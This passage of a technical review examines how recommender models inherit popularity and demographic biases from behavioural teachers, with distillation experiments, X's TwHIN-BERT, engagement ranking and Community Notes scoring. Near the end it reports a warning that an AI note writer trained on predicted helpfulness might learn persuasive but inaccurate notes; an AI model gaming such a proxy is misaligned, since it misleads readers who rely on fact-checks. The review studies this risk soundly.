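One reading is that the students' favouritism is less accurate than the teacher's. The plots clearly support this: the teacher over-recommends popular products, while the students often over-recommend products that are not popular. The other reading is that the students concentrate their recommendations on fewer products, which would amplify the bias in this report's sense. The paper gives no Gini-diversity for FREEDOM to compare with the students'. Its plots show FREEDOM on 44,083 warm products but the students on both warm and cold ones, and Gini-diversity depends on how many products compete and how their popularity varies. A fair test would calculate it for teacher and students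 on the same warm products, with the students given only the content. Meehan and Pauwels generated those recommendations for their plots, so the number should be easy to obtain.

The baseline, which had no teacher, gave much more even results, but it is too different from the students to show whether they inherited the bias. The 2026 follow-up provides a little more evidence by repeating the test with ALDI, a fourth student of FREEDOM, and adding a music dataset. All four students had Gini-diversity between 0.17 and 0.20 on the music data. Wei and colleagues' contrastive method, which learns behavioural vectors alongside the content model instead of copying a finished teacher, scored 0.19 on the same data. So such lopsided results can occur without copying FREEDOM, though both designs tie content to behavioural vectors.

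FREEDOM itself uses product content, so a student given the same text and images may imitate FREEDOM's vectors more easily than those of a teacher trained only on clicks. The results might therefore not carry over to such a teacher.

The text encoder could also contribute some of the bias towards popular products. For a bachelor's thesis, *Unfairness in Recommender Systems*, Angheluta (2025) built a film recommender from content features and tested each one separately. Recommendations based on titles favoured popular films about twice as much as those based on plot summaries. Angheluta suggests that famous titles appear more often in the encoder's training text. If so, a student could favour well-known products without learning to do so from the teacher.

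Meehan and Pauwels left it to future work to test what happens if engineers first remove the bias from the teacher, and no such test appears to have been published since. In *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation*, Meehan and Pauwels (2026) attribute the inherited bias to a mismatch between behavioural and content signals, and stop using a teacher. If they are right about the cause, a student whose teacher's vectors contained less information about popularity would have less of it to guess wrongly. Researchers could check this with the method of Loveland and colleagues, who set the lengths of the vectors before training, with an adjustable link to popularity, and do not use weight decay. They could build two teachers from the same clicks, one with a strong link and one with a weak link, and train identical students on them.

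Two features of the test set also limit the results. The cold products were a random sample of the catalogue, not truly new products, and a student trained on last year's products may do worse on this year's. The cold products were also ranked only against each other. In a shop that ranks them alongside warm products, an overestimated new product would have to outrank real best-sellers, which might considerably reduce its exposure.

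### Gender, language and region

Popularity is easy to study because every dataset contains it. But there seems to be no direct evidence on whether these student models inherit biases about gender, language or region. The closest studies examine either the teacher or the encoder.

On the teacher's side, *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (2021) tested seven common algorithms on Last.fm listening records and found that most of the algorithms intensified popularity bias for female users. *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias* (2023) proposes a way to measure whether behavioural vectors for podcasts are associated with listeners' gender, and examines genres including true crime and sports. A content student trained on such vectors could learn any association that can be predicted from a podcast's description. The words "true crime"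 in a description would presumably be enough to identify the genre.

In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and Walder (2024) studied music recommenders that learn from listening shaped by earlier recommendations. Most of the models reduced the share of music by local artists, and over time users in less represented countries such as Finland were affected most. An audio model trained on behavioural embeddings might reproduce some of this regional bias, since Dieleman's network at Spotify developed filters for Chinese pop and for rap in Spanish.

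The encoder can add its own associations. Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025) tested four audio models that had not learned from listening behaviour in *Beyond Genre*. For each model, they used training sets balanced by genre to find the direction in its vectors that best separates songs with female singers from other songs. They then counted how many songs in each genre fell on the female side. An unbiased model should put about half of a balanced test set there. MERT, which did best in the 2026 comparison of audio features for recommending new tracks, put far fewer than half of the metal, rock and hip-hop songs on the female side, and more than half of the electronic, R&B and soul songs. It also placed classical music firmly on the male side, while the other three models placed it on the female side. Two student models with the same teacher but different encoders could therefore start with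 opposite associations.

Angheluta's thesis has the only figures here that compare user groups under a content model. On a dataset of film ratings, accuracy differed less between men and women with the content-based recommender than with three collaborative filtering models (a standard deviation of 0.010, against 0.023 to 0.052). This is weak evidence because it comes from one dataset and the recommender was not trained on behavioural embeddings. At most, it suggests that using content does not by itself create a large accuracy gap between men and women.

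Correcting popularity bias does not necessarily correct other biases. In Lesota and colleagues' study, the model whose recommendations best matched users' taste for popular music was the worst at matching the mix of countries their music came from.

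## Two attempts to keep popularity out of the student

The 2025 study by Meehan and Pauwels does not show how much of the students' popularity bias came from their teacher, because it included no similar student trained without a teacher. Two other experiments come closer to answering this. One keeps the teacher but limits what the student learns from it, and the other drops the behavioural embedding and trains a content model directly on clicks.

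### A small model taught by a large one

Large recommenders tend to be more accurate than small ones but slower, so engineers sometimes distil a large one into a small one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Knowledge Distillation for Recommendation*, studied what this does to unpopular items. Their teacher used vectors of 100 numbers and their student vectors of 10. Unlike a content model, the student learns a vector for each item from the clicks, with the teacher's output as an extra training signal. The experiment can therefore use the same small model, trained on the clicks alone, as a control.

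They split the items in three datasets into a popular and an unpopular group, and measured recall in the top ten. The table shows recall for the unpopular group when the recommender is a standard matrix factorisation model:

| Recall of unpopular items | MovieLens (films) | Apps | CiteULike (research papers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large teacher | 0.0517 | 0.0164 | 0.0537 |
| Small model, no teacher | 0.0250 | 0.0109 | 0.0095 |
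| Small model, average of four existing distillation methods | 0.0180 | 0.0087 | 0.0079 |
| Small model, UnKD (the paper's new method) | 0.0311 | 0.0147 | 0.0208 |

All four existing methods made the small model worse on unpopular items in all three datasets, while making it better on popular ones. This happened on MovieLens even though the teacher's recall of unpopular films was 106.8% higher than that of the small model with no teacher. Chen and colleagues give the average drop on unpopular items as 22.4%, but the twelve figures in their table average 21.7%.

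One of the four methods, HTD, trains the student to reproduce the relations between the teacher's vectors, such as which items lie close together, and does not use the teacher's scores. So of the four, it is the most similar to the content models that copy behavioural embeddings. Its recall of unpopular items fell by 25%, 44% and 28% on the three datasets.

Most of the gap between teacher and student comes from the student's smaller size. On MovieLens, the smaller size alone lowers recall from 0.0517 to 0.0250, and the existing distillation methods lower it by another 0.0070 on average. Across the three datasets, size accounts for between 71% and 97% of the gap, and distillation accounts for the rest.

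### Why the teacher's ranking misleads

Chen and colleagues explain the drop with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. The user's tastes and the item's features determine how well the item suits the user. The item's features also influence its popularity. Suitability and popularity both affect the teacher's score, which the student learns from. A good distillation method would keep the influence of suitability and block that of popularity.

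The graph is an assumption, but some direct evidence supports the link between popularity and the teacher's scores. The top-ten lists from a standard matrix factorisation model contained a larger share of popular items than the test data did.

The way many methods choose training examples then makes the problem worse. They sample items according to the teacher's ranking, often with a probability proportional to

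e^(−rank/μ)

With μ = 10, the item in 1st place is about 20 times as likely to enter the training examples as the item in 31st place. If popularity alone lifts an item by 30 places, it appears in the student's training about 20 times as often, even if its advantage in the teacher's scores is modest.

This may explain how a teacher that is good at unpopular items can have students that are bad at them. Much of the teacher's information about unpopular items is probably in how it orders them further down the list, where items are seldom sampled. A student with ten numbers per item also has little capacity left for unpopular items after fitting the popular ones. HTD does not use the teacher's scores, so its results need another explanation. The paper says only that the same causal analysis applies to the teacher's vectors.

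### Comparing items of similar popularity

The new method, unbiased knowledge distillation (UnKD), sorts the items by popularity and divides them into groups with equal total clicks. For each user, it ranks the items within each group by the teacher's score and samples pairs of items from that ranking. The student learns to score the higher-ranked item in each pair above the other. Both items in a pair come from the same group, so the student doesn't learn from the teacher how to order items from different groups.

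The justification is a short lemma. If two items are almost equally popular, popularity adds almost the same amount to both of their scores, so ranking them by the teacher's score gives nearly the same order as ranking them with popularity's contribution removed.

Suppose the teacher's score for Ana is the product's fit to her taste plus a bonus for popularity:

| Product | Fit | Popularity bonus | Teacher's score |
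| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-selling tripod | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Best-selling camera bag | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Obscure lens | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Obscure filter | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The teacher ranks the tripod above the lens, although the lens suits Ana better. It correctly orders the two best-sellers and the two obscure products, and UnKD passes only these two comparisons to the student, discarding the four between a best-seller and an obscure product. The teacher gets two of those four wrong (tripod over lens, bag over filter) and two right (tripod over filter, lens over bag), so UnKD loses some useful information along with the errors. Using more groups makes the items within each group more alike but leaves fewer comparisons. Four groups gave about the best recall of unpopular items.

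Compared with the small model with no teacher, UnKD raised recall of unpopular items by 24% on MovieLens, 35% on Apps and 119% on CiteULike, without lowering recall of popular items. It still fell well short of the teacher. UnKD blocks the teacher's preference for popular items, but the student also trains on the raw clicks. These still influence how it compares a best-seller with an obscure product, so any preference it picks up from them remains.

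Chen and colleagues also trained the teacher with an existing method for reducing popularity bias, then distilled it with two of the older distillation methods. The students' recall of unpopular items rose in all twelve comparisons, which covered two types of recommender and three datasets. Some of the gains were tiny, such as from 0.0068 to 0.0073, and UnKD did better every time. Still, only the teacher's training changed, so this is good evidence that students inherit some of the bias. This kind of test is still missing for content models.

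### Why small models favour hits

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) object in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* that causal graphs of this kind assume popularity affects the scores but don't show how. They look for the mechanism in the scores themselves.

A recommender's scores form a table with one row per user and one column per item. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table into a sum of layers. Each layer has one number per user, one number per item and an overall strength, and it adds the product of the three to each cell. Lin and colleagues trained three types of recommender on three datasets and compared the item numbers in the strongest layer with the items' click counts. The two lists were nearly proportional, with a cosine above 0.98. This makes sense because the strongest layer is the single pattern that best describes everybody's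 clicks, and clicking on popular items is the behaviour users share most.

They also prove a lower bound for this cosine. Suppose the popularity of the g-th most popular item is proportional to g^(−α), with α above 2, and the model has enough capacity to fit the data. Then

cosine ≥ √[(2 − ζ(α)) / ζ(2α)], where ζ(α) = 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + …

For α = 3 the bound is 0.89, and it approaches 1 as clicks become more concentrated on a few items.

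The length of the vectors matters because a model with d numbers per vector can hold only d layers. Suppose the full table has four layers with strengths 10, 5, 4 and 3, and the strongest is the popularity layer. That layer makes up 100/150, or 67%, of the total squared strength. A model that can hold only two layers loses the weaker ones, which hold differences in taste, and the popularity layer's share rises to 80%. On MovieLens, models with shorter vectors recommended popular items more often. The strongest layer also grows fastest during training, so the bias is worst early on and then declines.

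The effect can be large even without a student. In data from the Chinese review site Douban, the most popular fifth of items received 86.3% of the interactions, but a matrix factorisation model gave them 99.7% of its recommendation slots.

This account predicts that, in the 2023 experiment, a model with 10 numbers per vector will serve unpopular items worse than one with 100. That difference makes up most of the gap in the first table. The account does not explain why adding a teacher makes the small model even worse, since it has 10 numbers per vector with or without the teacher. Distilling the same teacher into students of several sizes would show whether the harm from distillation also shrinks as the student grows.

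Lin and colleagues reduce the bias by penalising the strength of the top layer during training. On MovieLens, this raised NDCG@20 from 0.357 to 0.386 on an ordinary test set, and from 0.149 to 0.175 on one in which every item was about equally common. Strengthening the penalty improved accuracy at first, then reduced it. They conclude that popularity carries some real information about quality, and that engineers should aim to stop models from amplifying it without removing it entirely.

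### Later work on distillation

*Invariant Debiasing Learning for Recommendation via Biased Imputation* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about distillation. Its method infers different conditions from the data, then splits a user's preferences into a part that stays stable across them and a part that changes. Earlier work had discarded the changing part as biased. The paper tested its students on ratings of randomly displayed items, so a recommender's choice of what to show could not distort the test. A student that learned from both parts did better than one that learned only from the stable part. The gain was small for Yahoo music ratings (NDCG@5 of 0.674 against 0.669) and larger for coat ratings from only 290 users (0.469 against 0.428). The changing part mixes several kinds of bias, so this is only indirect evidence about popularity.

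Yi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation*, studied recommenders that generate the next item's identifier as a short sequence of codes. In on-policy distillation, the student generates recommendations and the teacher supplies probabilities for every possible next code. The researchers argue that the teacher's bias toward popular items compounds, because the student learns it, generates more popular items, and then gets even less feedback on the rest.

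Their results support this only in part. They measured how far the exposure of popular and unpopular items departed from demand for each group, with 0 meaning that exposure was exactly proportional to demand. Compared with the same model before distillation, the standard method made this imbalance worse on two datasets and better on two others. Accuracy on unpopular items rose or stayed about level. Their students were as large as their teachers, which may be why they avoided the consistent losses reported in 2023, but the models and methods also differ in many other ways.

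A more controlled comparison in the same paper gives stronger evidence of inheritance. Yi and colleagues trained two teachers for 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace, one mostly on examples with popular items and the other mostly on examples with unpopular ones. Their method, HERO, picks the teacher for each training example based on the popularity of the item the user chose. The imbalance was 0.74 in a simplified version of HERO, and 2.74 when they used the popular-item teacher for every example with the same student and the same other losses. The full method, which also trains the student on unpopular items it would rarely generate, reduced the imbalance from 0.74 to 0.39.

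### Training on clicks without a behavioural embedding

In their 2026 paper, Meehan and Pauwels dropped the behavioural embedding but kept the clicks. Their content model, SEMCo (short for Sampled Entmax for Cold-start), turns an item's text and images into a vector of length 1. It doesn't learn a separate vector for each customer. It adds up the vectors of the items the customer has chosen, and scores a new item by the dot product with that sum:

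score = y_new · (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ)

Because every vector has length 1, the score is the sum of the cosine similarities between the new item and the items already chosen. If a new lens has a similarity of 0.6 to Ana's tripod and 0.5 to her camera bag, its score is 1.1.

The model learns from clicks which items to treat as similar. Each training step uses a batch of 2,048 pairs, each with a customer and an item they chose. For each customer, the model has to pick out the item they chose from all the items in the batch. This pushes items that the same people choose towards similar vectors, as far as their content allows.

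Models for this task usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives a probability of exactly zero. Part of each update therefore goes toward lowering the scores of thousands of obviously irrelevant items. A sparse alternative called sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the rest add up to 1. For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. Sparsemax uses a threshold of 0.4 and gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The third item then has no effect on the update, which only trains the model to distinguish the two close candidates. Entmax is a family of functions that includes softmax, sparsemax and functions between them.

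The most accurate version of SEMCo also learns from a larger content model that trains alongside it. This is distillation too, but the teacher's vectors come from content. The table compares results on the Amazon electronics data, with the content-similarity figures taken from the 2025 study:

| Electronics, top 20 | NDCG | Gini-diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GoRec, which copies a behavioural embedding | 0.0171 | 0.152 |
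| Wei and colleagues' contrastive method | 0.0138 | 0.286 |
| Content similarity, with no training | 0.0188 | 0.431 |
| SEMCo with softmax | 0.0210 | 0.638 |
| SEMCo with sparsemax | 0.0217 | 0.623 |
| SEMCo with sparsemax and a larger content teacher | 0.0236 | 0.620 |

SEMCo's best version beat GoRec, the most accurate existing method in the 2026 paper, by 38% on accuracy. It also had more than twice the Gini-diversity of the contrastive method, which had the most even recommendations of the existing methods. The paper left out the simple content-similarity baseline, which had beaten GoRec the year before. GoRec scored almost the same in both studies, so the figures are roughly comparable, and SEMCo's lead over that baseline is about 26%. The table also shows that sparsemax improved accuracy but did not cause the more even recommendations, because the softmax version was slightly more even.

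### What made the recommendations more even

Meehan and Pauwels attribute the more even results to the absence of a collaborative filtering teacher. If they are right, much of the popularity bias comes from the behavioural embedding rather than the clicks. But SEMCo differs from the older students in other ways that could also reduce this bias.

Every vector in SEMCo has length 1, so no item can rise in everybody's ranking by having a long vector. In the 2025 study, evening out the lengths while keeping the behavioural embedding brought GAR and Heater about 70% of the way to SEMCo's Gini-diversity, and GoRec 37%. Length could therefore explain a large part of the improvement in evenness. It probably does not explain the gain in accuracy, because rescaling made all three students less accurate on this dataset.

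SEMCo's choice of wrong answers may also matter. When the model tries to pick out Ana's item, the wrong answers are the items that other customers in the batch chose. A best-seller is often the right answer, but it is also a wrong answer for many other customers. With ordinary softmax and a flexible enough model, the ideal score for an item is

log(share of clicks it gets from people like Ana / share of clicks it gets from everyone) + constant

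Suppose a best-selling lens gets 4% of clicks from people like Ana and 2% of all clicks, while an obscure filter gets 0.4% and 0.1%. The filter should score higher because its share among people like Ana is four times its overall share, while the lens's is twice, even though Ana is ten times as likely to click on the lens. This kind of training partly cancels the popularity in the clicks, so SEMCo's even results do not show that the clicks were harmless.

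Behavioural embeddings also don't always produce lopsided recommendations. On the clothing data, the contrastive method, which uses behavioural vectors, spread its recommendations almost as evenly as the best version of SEMCo (0.619 against 0.631).

A better test would train the same content encoder in four ways, with the same starting weights, product descriptions and clicks. Two versions would learn from a behavioural embedding and two directly from the clicks. In each pair, one version would let vector lengths vary and the other would fix them at 1, including those in the behavioural embedding. If only the two versions trained on the embedding gave uneven recommendations, the embedding would be the cause. If only the two versions with varying lengths did, the cause would be length.

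The second half of this design can follow *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026). Feng and Watanabe fix the vector lengths on each side of a comparison separately, which in a recommender means the customer's vector and the item's vector. Only the item's length can change a customer's ranking, because the customer's own length multiplies every score by the same amount. But the customer's length can still affect training, so all four versions should treat it the same way. In their recommendation tests, fixing the length on only one side gave better results than fixing both, so the experiment should report accuracy as well as evenness.

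The behavioural teacher should also train on the same batches and wrong answers as SEMCo. Repeating the experiment with wrong answers drawn evenly from the whole catalogue would then show how much SEMCo's sampling helped.

Fixing all lengths at 1 would still leave the popularity axis that *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* describes. In one recommender, an item's position along this axis correlated at 0.99 with its popularity. According to the paper, each click pulls an item's vector towards the vector of the user who clicked. A hit has so many users that their average is close to the average of all users, so training pulls every hit in roughly the same direction. The paper finds the axis by subtracting the average vector of the least popular items from that of the most popular ones. Researchers could do the same for each of the four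 content models and check whether a new item's position on the axis predicts how often the model recommends it.

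## Text models trained on engagement and on cross-partisan ratings at X

X (Twitter until July 2023) has trained language models on two records of how its users react to text. One contains likes, replies and reposts, and the other contains users' ratings of fact-checking notes. X gives a note a high score only when people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. The models differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but they give some idea of how much a company's choice of which behaviour to predict affects the resulting model.

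### From engagements to neighbouring tweets

TwHIN-BERT is a language model that turns tweets into vectors. Zhang, Malkov and colleagues (2022), in *TwHIN-BERT*, started from a graph of about 200 million users, 1 billion tweets and over 100 billion engagements, such as likes, replies and retweets. They gave each user a vector u, each tweet a vector t and each type of engagement a vector r, and scored a possible engagement as

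(u + r) · t

Training raises this score for real engagements and lowers it for fake ones, which the program makes by swapping in a different user or tweet. The tweet vectors are behavioural embeddings because they don't use the tweet's words.

The score equals u·t + r·t. The second term is the same for every user, so it can reflect, for example, that a tweet attracts a lot of replies. Only u·t measures the match between a particular user and a tweet, and it does not depend on the type of engagement. If Ana replies to a tweet to call its author an idiot, training pulls her vector and the tweet's together, much as if she had liked it.

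The program then searched for tweets whose vectors point in nearly the same direction, which means that similar people engage with them. Pairs of these tweets were used to train the language model. In the paper's example, a tweet about the bottom of the ninth inning is paired with one about three strikes. Baseball fans engage with both, but a model trained only on text might miss the link.

The student receives only the text. A contrastive loss pushes the two tweets in each pair together and away from the other tweets in the batch, so the student learns which tweets are neighbours without having to reproduce their behavioural vectors. Both the neighbour search and the loss use cosine similarity, so the lengths of the behavioural vectors do not affect the student. Length was an important way for Meehan and Pauwels's student models to inherit popularity bias. The student here could still inherit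 it from the direction of the vectors.

The student also has to fill in words that the program has hidden, which is how BERT, the model it takes its design from, learns language. The total loss is

L = L_social + λ L_masked

where λ sets the weight of the hidden-word task. Zhang and colleagues first trained the model on 6 billion tweets with hidden words alone, then on another billion with both losses.

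They also trained a second model on the same tweets with the same procedure, but only to predict hidden words. Most of the recommender studies lacked this kind of control. For each user, both models ranked 1,000 tweets, one of which the user had engaged with, and the researchers counted how often that tweet came in the top ten. Random guessing would put it there 1% of the time.

| | Text-only twin | TwHIN-BERT |
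| --- | --- | --- |
| Engaged tweet in top ten, average of 50 languages | 11.6% | 14.4% |
| English | 14.0% | 15.5% |
| Korean | 16.8% | 36.1% |
| Turkish | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Hashtag prediction (F1 score, average of 50 languages) | 53.7 | 54.6 |

The student clearly learned something from the engagement pairs about who engages with what, but the pairs helped much less with a task about the meaning of tweets. The result doesn't show what the student learned about audiences. Two tweets can attract the same people because they share a topic, politics or tone, or because Twitter's ranking algorithm showed both to the same users.

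### What people engage with and what they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how well engagement matches what users want. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten types of engagement, including replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about the tweets from both timelines, mixed in random order.

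The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations:

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more hostility towards a political out-group (+0.24) and left readers with a lower opinion of the other side (−0.17). Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm than with a chronological feed. So engagement was a poor proxy for what people said they wanted from political tweets, though it was a slightly better proxy than recency for tweets in general.

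The comparison uses accounts that people had chosen to follow, so those choices alone can't explain the extra anger. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The study covers a single moment, so it doesn't measure lasting effects on opinion.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The re-ranked timeline was less angry and less hostile than the engagement timeline, but nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of this small pool, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might do better. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their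 own side.

X has since replaced the ranking system, but it still ranks posts by predicted engagement. PPC Land's *x exposes algorithm secrets* reports that the code X released in January 2026 replaces hand-made features with a transformer built on Grok, the language model of X's parent company, xAI. According to *x algorithm*, a copy of X's description of a later release, the transformer predicts the probability of each type of engagement, and a post's score is a weighted combination of these probabilities.

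Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the public code from December 2026, lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". If that is right, a 1% chance of "not interested" cancels out a 79% chance of a like, so the current system may penalize unwanted posts much more than ranking by raw engagement would. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that Musk said in October that X was also developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading. Those measures are still proxies, since people can read an infuriating post to the end.

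Outsiders may find it harder to check the new system for bias, because the code of a trained model reveals little about what the model favours. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann says that older code openly showed a preference for Musk's posts, whereas a trained model now selects the posts.

### Whether TwHIN-BERT favours angry tweets

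A bias in Twitter's engagement ranking does not show that TwHIN-BERT has the same bias. The audit measured the output of a complete ranking system, which depended partly on the weights Twitter gave to each type of engagement. TwHIN-BERT, which doesn't rank tweets by itself, learned which tweets share an audience, and a tweet with ten likes can share an audience with one that has ten thousand.

It could still make such a bias easier to learn. Suppose angry tweets about a politician attract one group of users and calm ones attract another. The student should then put new angry tweets near the old ones, and a scoring layer trained on engagement could use this to rank them higher. A moderation tool could use the same information to rank them lower. In both cases, the preference would come from how the engineers used the vectors.

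Zhang and colleagues did not test TwHIN-BERT for bias toward anger, partisanship or popularity, but the matching model they trained on text alone would be a good control for such a test. Researchers could add the same scoring layer to both models, train it on the same engagements, and compare how each ranks angry and calm tweets that received similar engagement. If TwHIN-BERT ranked the angry tweets further above the calm ones than the text-only model did, that would be evidence that it had inherited a bias from the engagement pairs.

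### Scoring a note by support from both sides

Community Notes lets volunteers attach short corrections or context to posts. Other volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows only notes with broad support. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the program's original name, predict the rating that user u gives note n as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

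Here μ is the overall tendency to rate notes helpful, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is the note's own intercept. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's. The algorithm learns all these numbers from the ratings alone, and the viewpoint factor corresponds closely to the left-right political divide.

A recommender would use the whole sum to decide what to show Ana. Community Notes leaves out the viewpoint term at the end and scores the note by its intercept, i_n, so a note can't qualify just because raters who share its viewpoint like it. In the 2022 version, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40.

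As an example, suppose that left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1, and that μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. Fitting three notes with the penalties from the paper gives:

| Ratings | Share helpful | Note intercept | Note viewpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 left and 5 right, with 4 helpful on each side | 80% | 0.49 | 0 |
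| 8 right, all helpful; 2 left, both unhelpful | 80% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 right, all helpful; none from the left | 100% | 0.12 | 0.58 |

A simple vote would tie the first two notes and rank the third highest. The model gives only the first note a high enough intercept. For the second note, the right's average rating is 1 and the left's is 0. The intercept captures what the two sides' ratings have in common, and the viewpoint term captures how they differ.

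The last note has no ratings from the left, so its ratings could reflect either broad appeal or right-wing appeal. The model's penalties determine how it divides the note's extra support between the two. It penalises a squared intercept five times as heavily as a squared viewpoint factor, so it attributes five-sixths of the extra support to viewpoint.

There is some evidence that this works better than voting. In a survey of Twitter users from December 2021, people who saw notes chosen this way were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. When the notes were chosen by a supermajority vote, they were 22% less likely. Wojcik and colleagues had used that survey to select their algorithm, so the 26% reduction they found in a second survey is probably a better estimate of the algorithm's effect.

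The method also introduces a distortion by filtering out some raters. After fitting the model once, the program drops people who wrote poor notes and raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, then fits the model again. In 2022, these filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. They protect the system from careless or malicious raters, but they also remove people who often disagree with the emerging consensus.

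### Training text models to predict the raters

A new note has no ratings, so it is a cold item. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network on 2.1 million ratings to predict how a given person would rate a given note. Its inputs are text embeddings of the post and the note, plus the rater's generosity and viewpoint as estimated by the Community Notes algorithm. It achieved an AUC of 0.85 on later ratings held out from training.

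To score a new note, the program draws a random jury of past raters, predicts their ratings and runs the Community Notes calculation on the predictions. It draws each rating at random from the predicted probabilities, because always picking the most likely rating would produce a unanimous jury even if every juror had only a 60% chance of finding the note helpful.

De and colleagues used this jury to choose among 100 notes that a language model had written by combining existing notes. In a blind test with 42 people, participants preferred the jury's choice to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. That figure overstates the benefit because the test included only posts for which the simulated jury had already scored the new note above the existing ones. In a second test, participants preferred the jury's choice to a randomly selected note by the same language model 61.5% of the time. This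 comparison better measures what the ratings contributed, and it suggests that much of the improvement came from the language model.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed training the writer itself to get a high predicted intercept. They warned that such a writer might learn to produce persuasive but inaccurate notes, or settle into an "optimally inoffensive" style. Both risks are greater with this training than with choosing the best of 100 notes, because the writer can learn to write notes very unlike those people have rated.

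X now uses an AI note writer trained on this kind of data. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that includes CN Grok, a version of Grok with extra training on what people had found helpful in notes. The paper describes the training only in general terms, so it is unclear how closely it follows the 2025 proposal. In June 2026, the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed as helpful.

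Volunteers still decide which notes appear, but trained models filter the system's drafts before volunteers see them. In its largest feed, the system drafted notes for 76,787 posts but submitted notes for only 8,981. One of the filters is another version of Grok, trained to predict whether a note will earn helpful status. Another model can delete a submitted note after as few as three ratings if the note seems unlikely to succeed.

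The filter could create a feedback loop like the one in recommender systems. If it wrongly predicts that people will dislike a certain kind of note, the system rarely submits such notes and gets few ratings that could correct the mistake. Notes by people and other AI writers provide some protection. Among posts with a helpful note, 30% had no proposed note from any AI.

The filters also affect AI writers that were never trained on ratings. Before it can publish, every AI writer must pass a test by a small language model called ClaimOpinion, which X trained on past ratings and the reasons raters gave for them.

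### What the ratings may pass on

To choose which posts deserve a note, X's system also uses engagement, through a model whose inputs include likes, reposts, views and the author's follower count. This is practical because a note needs about ten ratings to succeed, and those are harder to get on a post few people see. But a system tuned to produce successful notes will tend to skip misleading posts with small audiences, even when a note on them would be accurate.

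The ratings also over-represent active volunteers. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studies a newer feature in which an AI drafts a note and volunteers suggest changes. People who rated these drafts had cast 936 ratings on average, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes, and their political viewpoints were more polarised. The AI adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement.

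That feature shows how unevenly people supply feedback, but not what a model would inherit by training on their comments, because it uses the comments to revise notes. A model trained on individual ratings, like the one behind Supernotes, gets 900 times as many examples from someone who has cast 900 ratings as from someone who has cast one. Drawing the jury evenly from all raters corrects for this in scoring, but not in training.

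Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is only a proxy for whether it is accurate. The Supernotes model receives the text of a note but not the pages it links to. It can learn that notes with respectable sources get good ratings, but it can't check whether a source supports the claim. X's filter can search the web and open links, so it is better able to check.

A model's use of safe wording is harder to trace to the ratings. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. The AI writer used ordinary commercial models with no extra training on ratings. Even so, when raters found fault with a note, they called it argumentative or biased less often if the AI had written it (15.4% against 22.3%). They more often said that the AI's note wasn't needed (36.6% against 25.7%), often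 because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI's notes cited Reuters almost five times as often as human notes did, and posts on X less than a quarter as often.

So a language model can write neutral, conventionally sourced notes without learning to do so from Community Notes. The starting model and the researchers' prompts, which asked for sources from across the political spectrum, probably explain much of the style. The ratings may also have had some indirect influence, because the researchers used ClaimOpinion as a filter.

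The neutral tone also didn't appeal equally to everyone. Li and Bakker's main model estimates that raters with a viewpoint of 0 scored the AI's notes 0.104 higher than the human notes, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). Their coefficients imply an advantage of about 0.10 at a viewpoint of −0.5, on the left, but only 0.01 at +0.5, on the right. Beyond about +0.55, the model predicts that people prefer the human notes. Training a text model to maximise the note intercept would reward narrowing this gap, so it might change more than the model's tone, such as which sources it cites or which claims it corrects.

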